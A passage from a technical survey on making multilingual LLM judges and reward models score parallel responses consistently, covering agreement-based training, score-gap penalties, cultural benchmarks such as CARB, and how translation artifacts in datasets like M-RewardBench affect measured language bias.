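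The English-anchored setting, which used weights of 0.1 for English and 10 for the other language, needs more care in a judge. In the 80% and 55% example, the probability of acceptance would stay at about 80% in English but rise above 99.99% in Hindi. This meets the method's definition of consistency, which allows the judge to be much more confident in one language than in the other. The difference is harmless when only the likelier verdict matters, but a filter that required 95% confidence would accept the Hindi answer and reject the English one.

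A developer training a judge that reasons before giving its verdict would need the version that uses reinforcement learning. Liu, Qi and colleagues tried this version only in English and Chinese and call the test a feasibility check. Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on school mathematics rose from 89.2% to 90.0% in English and from 83.6% to 86.8% in Chinese. No one seems to have tested either version on a judge.

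### Rewarding the answer that other languages give

*Cross-lingual Self-Consistency for Multilingual Reasoning with Language Models* uses reinforcement learning from the start. The model translates an English question into the other training languages and samples 32 solutions in each. Each solution ending in the answer y earns the reward

R = log q(y)

where q(y) is how often y appears in a target set of answers. The target can be the English answers, the answers in all languages pooled, or the answers in the solution's own language. The last option makes each language more certain without making the languages agree.

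The training used 1,000 English school mathematics problems without their correct answers. Average accuracy on MGSM, a set of 250 problems that people translated from English, rose from 33.1% to 40.9% for the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, from 44.2% to 59.3% for the 7-billion-parameter model, and from 55.2% to 76.9% for the 14-billion-parameter model.

Some of the improvement may not come from better reasoning. Before training, the largest model solved 49% of the problems in French and 66% in Thai. Thai is unlikely to be its stronger language, so the model may have made mistakes in French that had little to do with mathematics, such as presenting the answer in a form the scoring program couldn't read.

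A comparison of targets shows how much the other languages contributed, in points gained on MGSM:

| Target | 1.5 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Own language | +5.6 | +4.6 |
| English | +7.3 | +16.8 |
| All languages pooled | +7.8 | +15.4 |

For the smaller model, most of the gain came from making it more certain of its answers within each language. For the larger model, more than two thirds of the gain came from agreement across languages. The choice between English and pooling made little difference for either model.

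To use this method on a judge, a developer would replace the final answer with the verdict. This is untested, and the paper leaves tasks without checkable answers to future work. There are at least two reasons to expect weaker results.

Agreement between languages is much better evidence of correctness when there are many ways to be wrong. Suppose a model answers wrongly 30% of the time in each of two languages, independently. If its wrong answers are spread evenly over ten possibilities, two matching answers are right about 98% of the time. A yes-or-no judge with the same error rate has only one way to be wrong, so two matching verdicts are right about 84% of the time.

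The reward also pushes the judge towards certainty instead of towards the target distribution. If the English target is 80% acceptance, each Hindi acceptance gets a reward of log 0.8, or −0.22, and each rejection gets log 0.2, or −1.61. The average reward is −0.50 when the Hindi judge accepts 80% of the time, but −0.22 when it always accepts. Certainty is desirable for a mathematics problem with one right answer, but in a judge it removes the difference between a clear case and a borderline one. Subtracting the log of the judge's own probability for the verdict from the reward would fix this, since the average reward would then be highest when the two distributions matched.

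GRPO, the paper's training algorithm, usually divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. With only two verdicts, this division cancels the size of the difference between their rewards, so an English target of 51% would push the Hindi verdicts towards acceptance as strongly as a target of 99%.

### English, pooling and shared mistakes

Should a judge match English or all languages combined? Suppose the right verdict on an answer is to reject it, but the judge accepts it with probability 70% in Hindi, 75% in Telugu and 65% in Swahili. The table shows the target probability of acceptance under three rules, for two possible English verdicts:

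| Acceptance in English | English target | Average of the four | Product of the four |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 40%, reject | 63%, accept | 90%, accept |
| 2% | 2%, reject | 53%, accept | 21%, reject |

When English only slightly favours rejection, both pooled targets wrongly favour acceptance, the product more strongly than the average. If English is nearly certain, the product favours rejection too, but the average still favours acceptance. The same would happen if Telugu were the one language with the right verdict.

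Multiplying probabilities therefore works best when confidence is a good sign of accuracy. Liu, Fan and Fu tested whether it is for Jev, the judge that outputs probabilities directly. They measured how often a randomly chosen correct verdict had higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, which would be 50% if confidence were uninformative. The result was 84% when Jev checked exam answers, but only 60% when it rated responses and 55% when it rated summaries. On graded ratings, there would be little reason to give more weight to the languages in which Jev is more confident.

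English was the better target for Jev on exam questions. When its verdicts in English and a low-resource language differed, the English verdict was right far more often. Most of the errors it made only in the other language were wrong answers it accepted there but rejected in English. These made up 8.3% of all verdicts in low-resource languages and about 2% in the others. If several low-resource languages share this leniency, pooling their verdicts would spread it to other languages. Qwen3.8-27B mostly made the opposite error, rejecting correct answers, so the effect of pooling would depend on the judge.

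The possible benefit also varies by language and judge. Jev's verdicts differed from its English ones 22.5% of the time in Yoruba but only 3.2% of the time in Albanian. GPT-6.1 matched its English verdicts 97.8% of the time on average, so training it to copy them could change only about 2% of its verdicts in other languages on such questions.

If a judge wrongly accepts an answer in English, however, training on the English target teaches it to accept that answer in other languages too, including any in which it had rejected it. Pooling can correct such an error if enough of the verdicts in other languages are right. Fu and Lu's results offer a little evidence that the languages consulted needn't be as well-resourced as English. On XCOPA, SEMJ was right 62.0% of the time when it consulted only high-resource languages and 63.2% when it consulted only low-resource ones.

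Neither target helps when the judge makes the same mistake in every language. If it accepts a wrong answer with probability 60% in every language, its verdicts already agree, and a reward for matching the most likely verdict would push that probability towards 100%. Fu and Lu saw a mild form of this without any training, when agreement kept rising after the third round of reconsidering while accuracy fell. Only labels from outside the judge can reveal such errors. A developer could combine agreement training on unlabelled parallel responses with ordinary training on a smaller labelled set, and stop when accuracy in any language starts to fall.

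### Multilingual judges without an agreement term

Judges can also become more consistent by learning the right verdicts in many languages. In *MR3*, Anugraha, Hung and colleagues (2025) trained the mR3 judges on 100,000 examples in 72 languages. mR3 writes out its reasoning, a short explanation and a score, so it is a judge, although they call it a reward model. Training uses the standard next-token prediction loss, with nothing that compares languages.

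The data selection includes a kind of consistency check. A larger model, GPT-OSS-120B, judged each example under three conditions: with English instructions and reasoning, with translated instructions and English reasoning, and with both in the language of the example. Anugraha and colleagues kept only the examples it judged correctly all three times, and removed any that a smaller model could solve reliably. The check varies the language of the instructions and reasoning but not of the response, so it would not detect a gap in scores between versions of the same response in different languages.

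Anugraha and colleagues report that mR3 outperforms existing reward models on multilingual benchmarks, and that it improves significantly on its base model when it reasons in the language of the example. They found that English remained the strongest language for instructions and reasoning, although training on other languages narrowed the gap. These results concern accuracy, and no one seems to have published mR3's scores on parallel responses.

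Training a judge in several languages does not necessarily close the gap between its scores in different languages. Anugraha and colleagues list M-Prometheus as trained on 480,000 examples in six languages, yet Zhou, Resck and colleagues found that it still scored rejected Arabic safety responses about three quarters of a point below their English versions.

A more controlled experiment used parallel training data. Zubiaga, Soroa and Agerri (2026), in *Towards Reliable Multilingual LLMs-as-a-Judge*, translated 100,000 English examples into Spanish and Basque, each with a score from 1 to 5, and kept the English scores. They fine-tuned three 8-billion-parameter judges on one language at a time and on all three together. The test responses came from GPT-4o, which had been told to write answers deserving particular scores. The table shows the judges' average correlation with those intended scores,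 followed by their mean squared error:

| Training data | English | Spanish | Basque |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60, 1.69 | 0.47, 2.34 | 0.57, 2.05 |
| English only | 0.84, 0.77 | 0.66, 2.13 | 0.64, 1.69 |
| All three languages | 0.79, 0.92 | 0.79, 0.96 | 0.77, 1.03 |

With English training alone, the judges' error was more than twice as large in Spanish and Basque as in English. Training on all three languages made the errors nearly equal, but it also made the judges somewhat less accurate in English. Unlike the correlations, the errors also reflect any language offset. Copying the same score to parallel responses may have reduced such an offset, much as training on paraphrases with the same rating weakly penalizes inconsistency. But similar errors don't prove that the scores match, since scores could be slightly too high in one language and slightly too low in another.

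This simple method is the baseline that an agreement term would have to beat. If a developer already has a trustworthy score for each parallel response, training on those scores teaches the judge both accuracy and consistency. An agreement term is more useful for parallel responses without scores, which are much cheaper to produce. A fair test would train two judges on the same labelled data, add the agreement term for only one, and measure both accuracy and score gaps between languages on responses that neither had seen.

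## Quality differences that should survive

Squared penalties and neutral pairs both treat any score gap between parallel responses as an error. The argument for doing so has three premises:

1. The responses are translations of each other.
2. Translation preserves everything that bears on quality.
3. An evaluator should score only quality.

If all three are true of a pair, the two responses deserve equal scores. Whether all three are true depends on what the responses say and who will read them.

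### A proof, a pun and some legal advice

A proof that the square root of 2 is irrational satisfies all three premises. A competent Hindi version has the same steps in the same order, and a reader can check them equally well in either language. If a reward model scores the two versions 0.6 points apart, the entire difference is bias.

An evaluator that reads Hindi poorly might put the chance that a proof is valid at 95% in English and 70% in Hindi. Even if 70% is the best estimate it can make, the gap comes from a weakness in the evaluator, which training should fix. But training only on valid proofs could raise all Hindi scores, including those of invalid proofs. Adding parallel versions of invalid proofs prevents this, because the evaluator then has to learn to tell valid proofs from invalid ones in Hindi.

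The second premise fails for puns. Suppose a user asks for a joke and the English answer is that the bicycle fell over because it was "two-tired". A literal Hindi translation loses the double meaning and isn't funny, so it deserves a lower score. A defender of equal scores can reply that a good translator would write a different joke that works in Hindi. The second premise then holds, but only by giving up the first, because the two responses no longer say the same thing and one joke may be funnier than the other.

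Japanese verbs mark politeness in a way that English verbs don't. Someone translating a company's reply to a customer into Japanese has to choose a politeness level, and the plain form would sound rude. A translation that uses the plain form should score lower than the English original, which cannot contain this mistake. Better translation data would often remove the mistake, but a translator who sees only an English sentence may not know who is speaking to whom. An evaluator that has learned to ignore politeness levels would also ignore them in replies that a model wrote directly in Japanese.

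Legal advice can be translated accurately and still be wrong for its new readers. Buyers in Germany can return most goods they order online within 14 days without giving a reason, but buyers in the United States have no such general right. Advice describing this right will mostly reach people it applies to when it is in German, but often won't when it is in English. However, language doesn't determine country, since a German speaker may live in Texas and an English speaker in Dublin. If the prompt names the country, both versions are equally right or equally wrong and should get equal scores. The case for scoring them differently therefore applies only to prompts that don't specify the country.

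Whether a correct but stilted translation should get the same score as the original depends on what the developer means by quality. A filter for dangerous medical advice should ignore style and score the two equally. A reward model for training a writing assistant should give the stilted version a lower score. When the stilted wording comes from the translator, not from the model whose answers the evaluator will later score, the developer has a reason to find better training texts, but that doesn't justify teaching the evaluator to ignore stilted writing.

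Some score gaps between languages reflect only how people use the scale. Zhou, Resck and colleagues note that a restaurant rated 3.5 on the Japanese site Tabelog is often excellent, while one rated 4.5 on Google Maps in the United States can be ordinary. A reward model that learned from Japanese raters as strict as Tabelog's would score Japanese answers lower than equally good English ones. Removing that difference loses nothing, because it doesn't help identify which Japanese answer is better.

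### Why a penalty shrinks bias and quality alike

A developer would like to remove the bias and keep the real differences, but a penalty sees only the total gap. For one pair of parallel responses, let δ be the real difference in quality, b the bias, and d the score gap after training. Without a penalty, the gap would be δ + b. Suppose the rest of the training pulls the gap towards that value while the penalty pulls it towards zero. Training then minimises

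(d − (δ + b))² + λd²

where λ is the strength of the penalty. The derivative with respect to d is 2(d − δ − b) + 2λd. Setting it to zero gives

d = (δ + b) / (1 + λ)

Only the sum of δ and b enters the result, so the penalty shrinks both by the same factor. With a real difference of 0.4 and a bias of 0.6:

| λ | Score gap after training | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | +0.60 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | +0.27 |
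| 1.5 | 0.40 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.20 | −0.20 |
| 99 | 0.01 | −0.39 |

At λ = 1.5 the gap happens to be right, and at λ = 99 the penalty erases almost all of the real difference. The correct λ is b/δ, so a developer would already have to know the bias to choose it. This ratio also varies between responses, while λ is usually the same for all of them. For the proof, where δ is zero, a stronger penalty is always better.

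A penalty that shrinks the score gap between languages can't produce the right gap when the evaluator's bias and the real quality difference have opposite signs. Suppose a stilted Hindi version deserves 0.4 points less than the English one, but the evaluator scores Hindi 0.6 points too high. Hindi then starts 0.2 points ahead, and the penalty can reduce that lead towards zero but can't put Hindi 0.4 points behind. This combination may be common, since evaluators often score lower-resource languages too high and translation is more likely to make a text worse than better.

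When a reward model is trained on same-language pairs, the penalty can remove even more of a real quality difference than the formula implies. The Bradley-Terry loss doesn't change when the scores of both Hindi responses to a prompt shift by the same amount, so nothing counteracts the penalty on that part of the gap. If both Hindi responses really are 0.4 points worse, even a weak penalty can eventually erase the full 0.4-point difference.

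### CARB, a benchmark of cultural knowledge

Real differences between languages seem most likely in cultural matters. In September 2025, *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* introduced CARB, a benchmark that tests whether reward models and judges recognise culturally appropriate answers. It covers everyday customs, values, safety and idioms in ten cultures, each identified with one language. The prompts draw on sources such as the World Values Survey, a guide to national customs and collections of toxic text. GPT-4o turned statements about customs into questions and translated them, and annotators corrected the results.

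Each of the 8,576 items has one good answer and three bad ones, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. The researchers produced the good answers by giving a language model reference material from the right culture, and the bad ones by giving models material on the same topic from another culture, such as American customs for a question about China. The best judge, Qwen3-235B, chose correctly 76.5% of the time, and the best reward model, Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, did so 73.0% of the time. Questions about values were the hardest.

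The human check on these answers is weaker than the main text suggests. The main text reports over 80% agreement between annotators, but an appendix table gives 72.5% on whether the good answers were appropriate and 81.1% on whether the bad ones were wrong. Annotators also worked partly from GPT-4's back-translations, which could easily hide a mistake in Japanese politeness.

CARB seems to measure something that translated benchmarks miss. The researchers used 17 reward models to train a language model with GRPO and then tested it on cultural tasks. The reward models' accuracy on CARB explained more than 60% of the variance in the results, compared with less than 10% for their accuracy on the translated M-RewardBench.

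### Does consistency go with cultural knowledge?

In the paper, reward models that were more accurate on CARB scored translated responses more consistently. This finding is based on five reward models and 100 questions about customs in each language, and the researchers translated the responses but not the prompts. The most accurate model was fairly consistent on Chinese prompts, while the next two favoured English responses.

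A related test changed responses to questions about Arabic, Chinese and Spanish customs in four ways. One change made the answer wrong by replacing the central custom with a different one. The others removed the name of the culture, rephrased the response or translated it. The best reward model's scores changed a lot when the custom was wrong and little after the other changes, while the weaker models' scores did the opposite.

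These results answer a crude version of the worry about erasure by showing that a reward model can detect cultural mistakes and still give similar scores across languages. The most likely explanation is that a model with strong multilingual ability does better at both.

Comparing five existing reward models can't show the effect of adding a consistency penalty to one of them. Training for consistency can reduce accuracy. When Liu, Qi and colleagues trained question-answering models to make English agree with Yoruba, consistency improved but English accuracy fell by 16 points.

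The test also assumes that every translated response is as good as the original. If a reward model correctly marked down a Japanese translation for rudeness, its consistency score would fall. And because only the response changed language, a Chinese question might get an answer in Spanish, which many users would consider a failure. CARB instructs judges to make sure that responses are in a particular language, although the printed instructions have "None" where the language's name should be. The paper nevertheless classes the language of a response as a superficial feature that should not affect its score.

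Finally, many questions about customs name the culture, like the paper's example of what to do before entering a Japanese home. The right answer to these questions is the same in any language, so they don't cover cases like the legal advice, where the right answer depends on the language.

### Judges that write cultural criteria first

The paper's training method, Think-as-Locals, is meant to improve cultural judgment. It uses GRPO to train a judge to write evaluation criteria that suit the culture and then choose between two responses. The judge receives a reward of +1 for a correct choice and −1 for a wrong one. A second reward measures how much the criteria raise the probability of the correct verdict. If that probability is 0.55 without the criteria and 0.85 with them, the second reward is 0.30.

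On the Arabic, Chinese and Japanese parts of CARB, training raised the accuracy of a judge based on Qwen2.5-7B from 62.6% to 78.8%. Much of that gain probably came from the training data, since another method with the same base model and data reached 75.5%. In a repeat of the test with altered responses, the trained judge reacted more to wrong customs and less to translation and rephrasing.

Written criteria could preserve real quality differences, because a judge can state that a reply to a Japanese customer must be polite and apply that standard only where it applies. But Think-as-Locals has no consistency term, and its judge compares responses instead of scoring them, so its results don't show whether parallel responses would get equal scores, or whether they should.

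### When consistency training removes cultural knowledge

Models that answer questions allow a more direct test of erasure. *Mitigating Cross-Lingual Cultural Inconsistencies in LLMs via Consensus-Driven Preference Optimisation* (Resck, Augenstein and Korhonen, 2026) starts from a failure that almost anyone would want to fix. Even with the information that the user is British, a model names Shakespeare when asked about literature in English and Cervantes when asked in Spanish.

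One study took everyday questions from BLEnD, a benchmark of cultural knowledge, removed references to particular countries, and asked each model the same multiple-choice questions in eight languages. The target was the answer the model chose in the most languages, provided it chose that answer in at least two and no other answer tied. If the model chose A in four languages, B in two, and C and D in one each, the target was A. The study then trained the model with DPO to prefer A in every language, using B as the rejected answer in the languages where the model had chosen B.

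The table shows the effect on agreement between languages, on how often the model followed a stated nationality, and on BLEnD accuracy. Agreement is a version of Fleiss' kappa that counts every invalid answer as a disagreement, and the other figures are percentages:

| Model | Agreement | Followed stated nationality | Accuracy, countries in the training data | Accuracy, other countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
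| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.31 → 0.41 | 42.4 → 43.2 | 62.7 → 62.4 | 59.5 → 59.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.41 → 0.48 | 49.9 → 43.1 | 69.8 → 62.0 | 62.2 → 56.7 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.58 → 0.66 | 58.4 → 55.9 | 72.7 → 71.1 | 65.7 → 63.3 |

All three models became more consistent by similar amounts, but Qwen's test scores barely fell, while Gemma's fell about two points on each test and Llama's fell between 5.5 and 7.8. Llama also had the smallest gain in agreement, so a developer couldn't have predicted the drop in its scores from how much consistency improved. A variant with a softer definition of consensus recovered most of Llama's losses.

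Resck and colleagues attribute those losses to Llama's narrower coverage of languages and its stronger tendency to match its answers to the prompt's language. The losses could also be ordinary damage from fine-tuning. Training on the same number of unrelated preference pairs would help tell these explanations apart.

The losses don't seem to come from one culture replacing the others. The target answers favoured the United States somewhat more than the original models did, but after training, no model's rate of choosing answers associated with any one country had changed by more than 1.2 points. Resck and colleagues recommend checking those rates before deployment. This is worthwhile, but Llama would have passed the check, so a developer also needs to test cultural knowledge directly.

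They also point out that a model which gives a Mexican user the American answer in every language is consistent, but its answer isn't adapted to the user. An evaluator could fail the same way by scoring the American answer equally high in Spanish and English.

Resck and colleagues advise using consistency training only when the prompt states which culture the answer should fit. The same rule makes sense for evaluators and would also cover the legal advice. A prompt that names Germany can safely go into the parallel data, but one that doesn't specify a country probably shouldn't.

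Where a developer does train an evaluator on cultural questions, its English scores are a doubtful target for other languages. Soegeng, Sutanto and Nguyen (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Consensus*, observe that English prompts typically give the best general performance but often a Western-centred view of culture. They hypothesise that models hold richer cultural knowledge in their representations of local languages. If they are right, training the evaluator to match its English scores would discard some of its best information about other cultures.

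### Penalising only the average

A penalty on each language's average gap leaves differences between individual responses alone. Suppose a reward model adds 0.6 to every Hindi score, and four Hindi responses differ from their English versions in real quality by the amounts shown. The last two columns compare a penalty on every response, with λ = 1.5, against removing the average gap of 0.5:

| Hindi response | Real difference | Original gap | Penalty on every response | Average removed |
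|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proof | 0 | 0.6 | 0.24 | 0.1 |
| Stilted answer | −0.4 | 0.2 | 0.08 | −0.3 |
| Failed pun | −1.0 | −0.4 | −0.16 | −0.9 |
| Advice that fits Indian law | +1.0 | 1.6 | 0.64 | 1.1 |

Subtracting the average gap leaves each gap only 0.1 too high, because it also removes the average real difference of −0.1. The penalty on every response leaves the pun's gap 0.84 too high.

The example flatters this method, because the bias is the same for every response. In the reward models that Zhou, Resck and colleagues tested, correcting averages left most of the squared gap in place, and how much of that remainder is bias is hard to tell from their data. Their model of a score is

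score = f(x) + β × NLL + b(language) + noise

where NLL is the measure of how surprising the text is to the model. The content term f(x) is the same in every language, so the equation assumes that translation never changes quality. If a Hindi version really is worse, the difference has to appear in one of the other terms, where it looks like uncertainty, language bias or noise.

### Tolerating small gaps

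A developer could also ignore gaps below some limit t and penalise only the excess:

λ × max(0, |d| − t)²

With t = 0.5, the penalty would not apply to a real difference of 0.4, or to a bias of 0.4 on every Hindi response. In the table, even a very strong penalty of this kind would reduce the proof's gap only from 0.6 to 0.5.

Removing the average first solves that problem. The proof and the stilted answer then fall within the limit, with gaps of 0.1 and −0.3. But the penalty would push the pun's gap from −0.9 to −0.5 and the legal advice's from 1.1 to 0.5, although these are the largest real differences. Large gaps can also come from mistranslations, so it would be better for someone to read those pairs than to penalise them automatically. The limit should also be a fraction of the spread of scores, so that it can't be met just by shrinking every score.

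Liu, Qi and colleagues penalise movement away from the original model, a less selective restraint that holds back useful corrections along with harmful ones.

### Restricting the penalty to mathematics and code

Equal scores are easiest to justify for mathematics and code, so a developer could apply the penalty only there. Resck and colleagues note that CALM, the majority-vote method, is similarly limited to questions that don't depend on culture.

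The drawback is that the score gap is smallest where the penalty is safest. In the standardised reward scores that Zhou, Resck and colleagues report, the difference between the highest- and lowest-scoring languages was:

| Category | Spread across languages | Greek minus English |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning (mathematics and code) | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| Chat | 0.97 | 0.77 |
| Safety | 1.46 | 1.46 |
| Hard chat | 1.62 | 1.62 |

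Formulas and code are largely the same in every version, which probably explains part of the difference. A correction that closed the reasoning gap between Greek and English would remove less than a third of the safety gap, unless training on mathematics taught the reward model something more general.

There is some reason to doubt that it would. For two of the four reward models, uncertainty accounted for most of the explained variance in reasoning scores, while the identity of the language accounted for most of it in chat and safety. If the gaps have different causes, fixing one may not fix the other. The training on English paraphrases in *reWordBench* is more encouraging, since its benefits extended to kinds of changes the reward model had not seen.

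The boundary is also not always clear. For example, an answer that explains a proof to a child in Japanese needs the right tone as well as correct steps.

### Scoring content and expression separately

An evaluator could score a response's content and expression separately, and a developer could then penalise only the gap in content. In the stilted Hindi example, the content score has a bias of +0.6 and the expression score has a real difference of −0.4. A strong penalty on the content gap removes the bias and leaves the correct total gap of −0.4, which no penalty on the total score could produce.

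This would work for politeness and stilted writing. It wouldn't help with the pun, whose content can't be separated from its wording, or with the legal advice, whose content is right for one reader and wrong for another. Expression scores could also have their own offset, which the content penalty would not correct.

Separate scores are not enough. URM-LLaMA predicts five attributes of each response, yet its scores differed significantly between languages. The developer would still need training data that rates content and expression separately, and a check that the content score doesn't change when only the style does.

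### Asking bilingual raters

All of these safeguards rely on a guess about which gaps are real. People who read both languages well can provide evidence. If they estimate the real difference between two versions as e, the penalty can pull the gap towards e instead of zero:

(d − (δ + b))² + λ(d − e)²

The minimum is now at d = (δ + b + λe)/(1 + λ). With a strong penalty, the gap approaches e, so an accurate rating preserves the real difference and removes the bias. In the earlier example, a rating of 0.3 would be much closer to the true gap of 0.4 than the zero target of an ordinary penalty.

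The same idea works with preference labels. If 60% of bilingual raters prefer the Hindi version, changing a neutral pair's label from 0.5 to 0.6 makes the loss lowest when the Hindi version scores log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, higher than the other version.

Bilingual raters may hold one language to a stricter standard than the other. They are also expensive, but a developer doesn't need them to rate every pair. If the rated differences have a standard deviation of 1 point, 100 randomly chosen pairs would estimate the average real difference for a language with a standard error of 0.1 points. The developer could then remove only the part of the average score gap that the ratings don't support.

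## Parallel data that is itself translated

Parallel responses nearly always come from translation, so when a developer trains an evaluator to score them alike, translation errors make the training labels wrong.

### Three ways to get parallel responses

Machine translation costs almost nothing per response, so developers can cover dozens of languages. It sometimes changes the meaning, particularly in lower-resource languages, and even its accurate translations contain translationese.

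Human translation costs far more than machine translation and avoids most errors of meaning, but it doesn't remove translationese. *An Investigation of Translationese in the Generations of Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) trained a classifier to tell translated text from original text, using training data that contained no machine translations. In English, the classifier labelled 90% of machine translations as translated, so human and machine translations seem to share many traces.

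The third way is to give writers in each language the same brief, such as explaining to an adult how to take a painkiller. This avoids translation, but it is the most expensive method because it needs writers who know the subject in every language. The answers will also differ in content and quality, so labelling any one pair "equally good" would be a guess.

Independent answers can still provide an estimate of the average gap. Suppose the quality of answers varies between writers with a standard deviation of 1 point. The difference between two answers then has a standard deviation of 1.4 points, which would hide a bias of 0.5 points in any single pair. Over 200 briefs, the average difference has a standard error of 0.10 points if each pair comes from different writers. But the average measures bias only if the writers are equally good in both languages.

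Mixing translated and original text can cause a different problem. For the safety part of MM-Eval, Son and colleagues used Google Translate for the unsafe responses, while GPT-4o-mini wrote the safe ones directly in each language. They found the safe responses more fluent. A reward model trained on such pairs could learn to penalize translated text instead of unsafe text. When the pairs are used to test a judge, the difference in fluency should make the safe response easier to pick, yet GPT-4o chose it only 37.6% of the time.

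### A dosage error in training

Suppose an English answer tells a patient to take "two tablets twice a day", and the Hindi translation says "two tablets every two hours". The daily dose rises from 4 tablets to 24. A reward model that works well in both languages correctly scores the Hindi version 3 points lower.

The developer doesn't notice the error and labels the pair "equally good". The score gap d, Hindi minus English, is −3. The slope of the neutral-pair loss is tanh(d/2), so its size here is tanh(1.5) = 0.905, close to its maximum of 1. Training pushes the Hindi score up and the English score down, which rewards the dangerous dose and penalises the correct one.

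The model could reduce this loss by raising all its Hindi scores, but that would increase the loss on accurately translated pairs. It could also give less weight to how often the patient takes the tablets, which would make it worse at judging medical answers in both languages.

A reward model that is too weak in Hindi to detect the error gives both versions the same score, so training on the pair doesn't change it. The wrong label does the most harm to a model that interprets both texts correctly.

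The table compares this pair with an accurate translation that the model scores slightly too high. The squared penalty is again d²/4.

| Hindi version | Score gap | Size of neutral-pair slope | Size of squared-penalty slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate, scored too high | +0.5 | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| Wrong dose | −3 | 0.905 | 1.50 |
| Wrong dose, scored even lower | −6 | 0.995 | 3.00 |

At a gap of 3 points, the wrong dose pulls on the scores 3.7 times as hard as the accurate translation does when training uses a neutral pair, and 6 times as hard when it uses a squared penalty. If 5% of the pairs contained such an error and the rest had a gap of 0.5, the errors would supply 16% of the total pull with neutral pairs and 24% with a squared penalty.

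A large gap between the scores of an answer and its translation can mean that the translation is bad, or that it is accurate and the evaluator is badly biased. A loss that ignores very large gaps would filter out some bad translations, but it would also ignore the pairs that most need correcting. Telling the two cases apart requires separate information about the translation.

### How M-RewardBench was made

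The broadest measurement of the score gap depends on the translations in M-RewardBench. In *M-RewardBench*, Gureja, Miranda and colleagues (2024) explain that they translated the English RewardBench with the Google Translate API and then had people check the results. Zhou, Resck and colleagues are wrong to describe the benchmark as professionally human-translated "rather than machine translated".

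They removed items whose prompts contained several translation errors or depended on English, such as a request for two words that rhyme with "moon". They also removed some programming tasks that machine translation handled badly. This filtering removed about 4% of the items, leaving 2,869 of the original 2,985. Their stated criterion applies to prompts, but errors in the responses also affect the score gap.

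To check whether the preference labels had survived translation, they showed native speakers a sample of items and asked which response was better. Agreement with the original labels rose after filtering and refinement:

| Language | Agreement before | Agreement after |
|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 84.1% | 94.2% |
| Indonesian | 86.7% | 95.3% |
| Spanish | 80.0% | 98.0% |

Better translations may explain only part of the rise. Most disagreements were on safety items where the annotator had preferred a helpful but harmful answer to a refusal. Gureja and colleagues discussed these cases with the annotators and updated the labels.

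The final agreement is high enough to support using these three languages to test ranking. It gives weaker support for measuring score gaps, because translation can make a response better or worse than its English original without changing which response in the pair is better.

### Does this undermine the measured gap?

English is the only language in the benchmark whose texts are not translations. A general preference for translated text could therefore explain why the reward models scored English lowest, but not why scores differ among the other 22 languages. The standardised reward scores span 1.08 from Greek to English. Without English, they still span 0.92, from Greek down to Chinese and Indonesian.

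Differences in translation quality could explain some of the remaining range. Machine translation is generally worse in languages with less text, and the reward models scored those languages higher. Translation errors would normally lower the score of a good response, but Zhou, Resck and colleagues compared rejected responses, and a bad translation might hide the flaws in a rejected response and so raise its score. Nobody seems to have tested this conjecture on these data.

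Errors in individual translations would show up as language-by-item variation, which made up 18.8% of the variance in the corrected scores. Zhou, Resck and colleagues don't report checking those items for translation errors. Some of this variation may therefore come from reward models correctly giving different scores to texts whose meaning changed in translation.

A second set of translations could help answer both questions. Gureja and colleagues also translated the benchmark with NLLB 3.3B, a weaker system, and tested ten evaluators on both versions. Accuracy was 1 to 3 points higher with Google Translate, and the best score was 83.5% with Google Translate and 81.2% with NLLB. They didn't compare score levels. If the score gap between languages were similar in both versions, translation quality would be a less likely cause.

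The accuracy results suggest that translation is part of the reason evaluators appear weaker outside English. On average, judges were about 3% less accurate in the other languages than in English, and reward models that output a score directly were more than 8% less accurate. Changing only the translator moved accuracy by 1 to 3 points. Gureja and colleagues didn't test human translations, so it is unclear how much of the remaining drop better translations would remove.

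### Earlier evidence from translated benchmarks

Researchers had already found such effects in models that classify text. Artetxe, Labaka and Agirre (2020), in *Translation Artifacts in Cross-lingual Transfer Learning*, studied tasks including natural language inference, where a model predicts whether one sentence follows from another. Translating the two sentences separately can reduce the number of words they share, for example if "sofa" is translated differently in each. Models of the time relied heavily on shared words, so translation itself affected their results.

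Artetxe and colleagues concluded that some earlier findings about transfer between languages needed reconsidering. By accounting for these effects, they improved the best results on XNLI, a translated inference benchmark, by 4.3 points for methods that translate the test into English and by 2.8 points for methods that apply an English-trained model directly to other languages.

A prompt and its response could lose shared wording in the same way. If a Hindi answer uses a different word for a symptom than the Hindi question does, an evaluator may rate it as less relevant. Translating the whole conversation together should reduce this risk.

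Later research found problems with translated test data in other tasks. *Gold vs. Translation* (2026) cites a 2019 study by Zhang and Toral in which translated test sets inflated human ratings of machine translation systems and could change their ranking. It also cites a 2025 analysis by Plaza Ortiz and colleagues of the Spanish version of MMLU, a general knowledge test. They found that a significant share of the models' errors came from translation problems, such as ambiguous answer choices and mistranslated technical terms.

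By contrast, *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation* (2026) estimated how models would rank without translation errors and found that the errors mainly shift absolute scores, not rankings. The errors should therefore matter little for leaderboards, but they may matter more for work on the score gap, which compares absolute scores. However, the study examined benchmark results, not the scores that evaluators give.

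### Testing on the same kind of translation

Consistency training can appear to succeed because the test texts come from the same translation process as the training texts. Suppose a reward model adds 0.2 points to anything in Hindi and another 0.4 to anything translated. English originals and their Hindi translations then differ by 0.6. Training could close that gap in at least two ways:

| Reward model | Bias on translated Hindi | Bias on native Hindi |
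|---|---|---|
| Before training | +0.6 | +0.2 |
| Lowers every Hindi score by 0.6 | 0 | −0.4 |
| Lowers only scores of text that looks translated | 0 | +0.2 |

Both trained models would score perfectly on a test that uses translated responses. But the first now scores native Hindi writing 0.4 points too low, a larger error than before training, and the second still has its original bias on native writing. The classifier result suggests that a model could learn to recognise translated text well enough to behave like the second model.

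According to *Gold vs. Translation*, Park and colleagues (2024) found that other models trained on translated data adapted to the traces of translation, which inflated their apparent performance on benchmarks with the same traces. No comparable experiment on evaluators seems to have been published.

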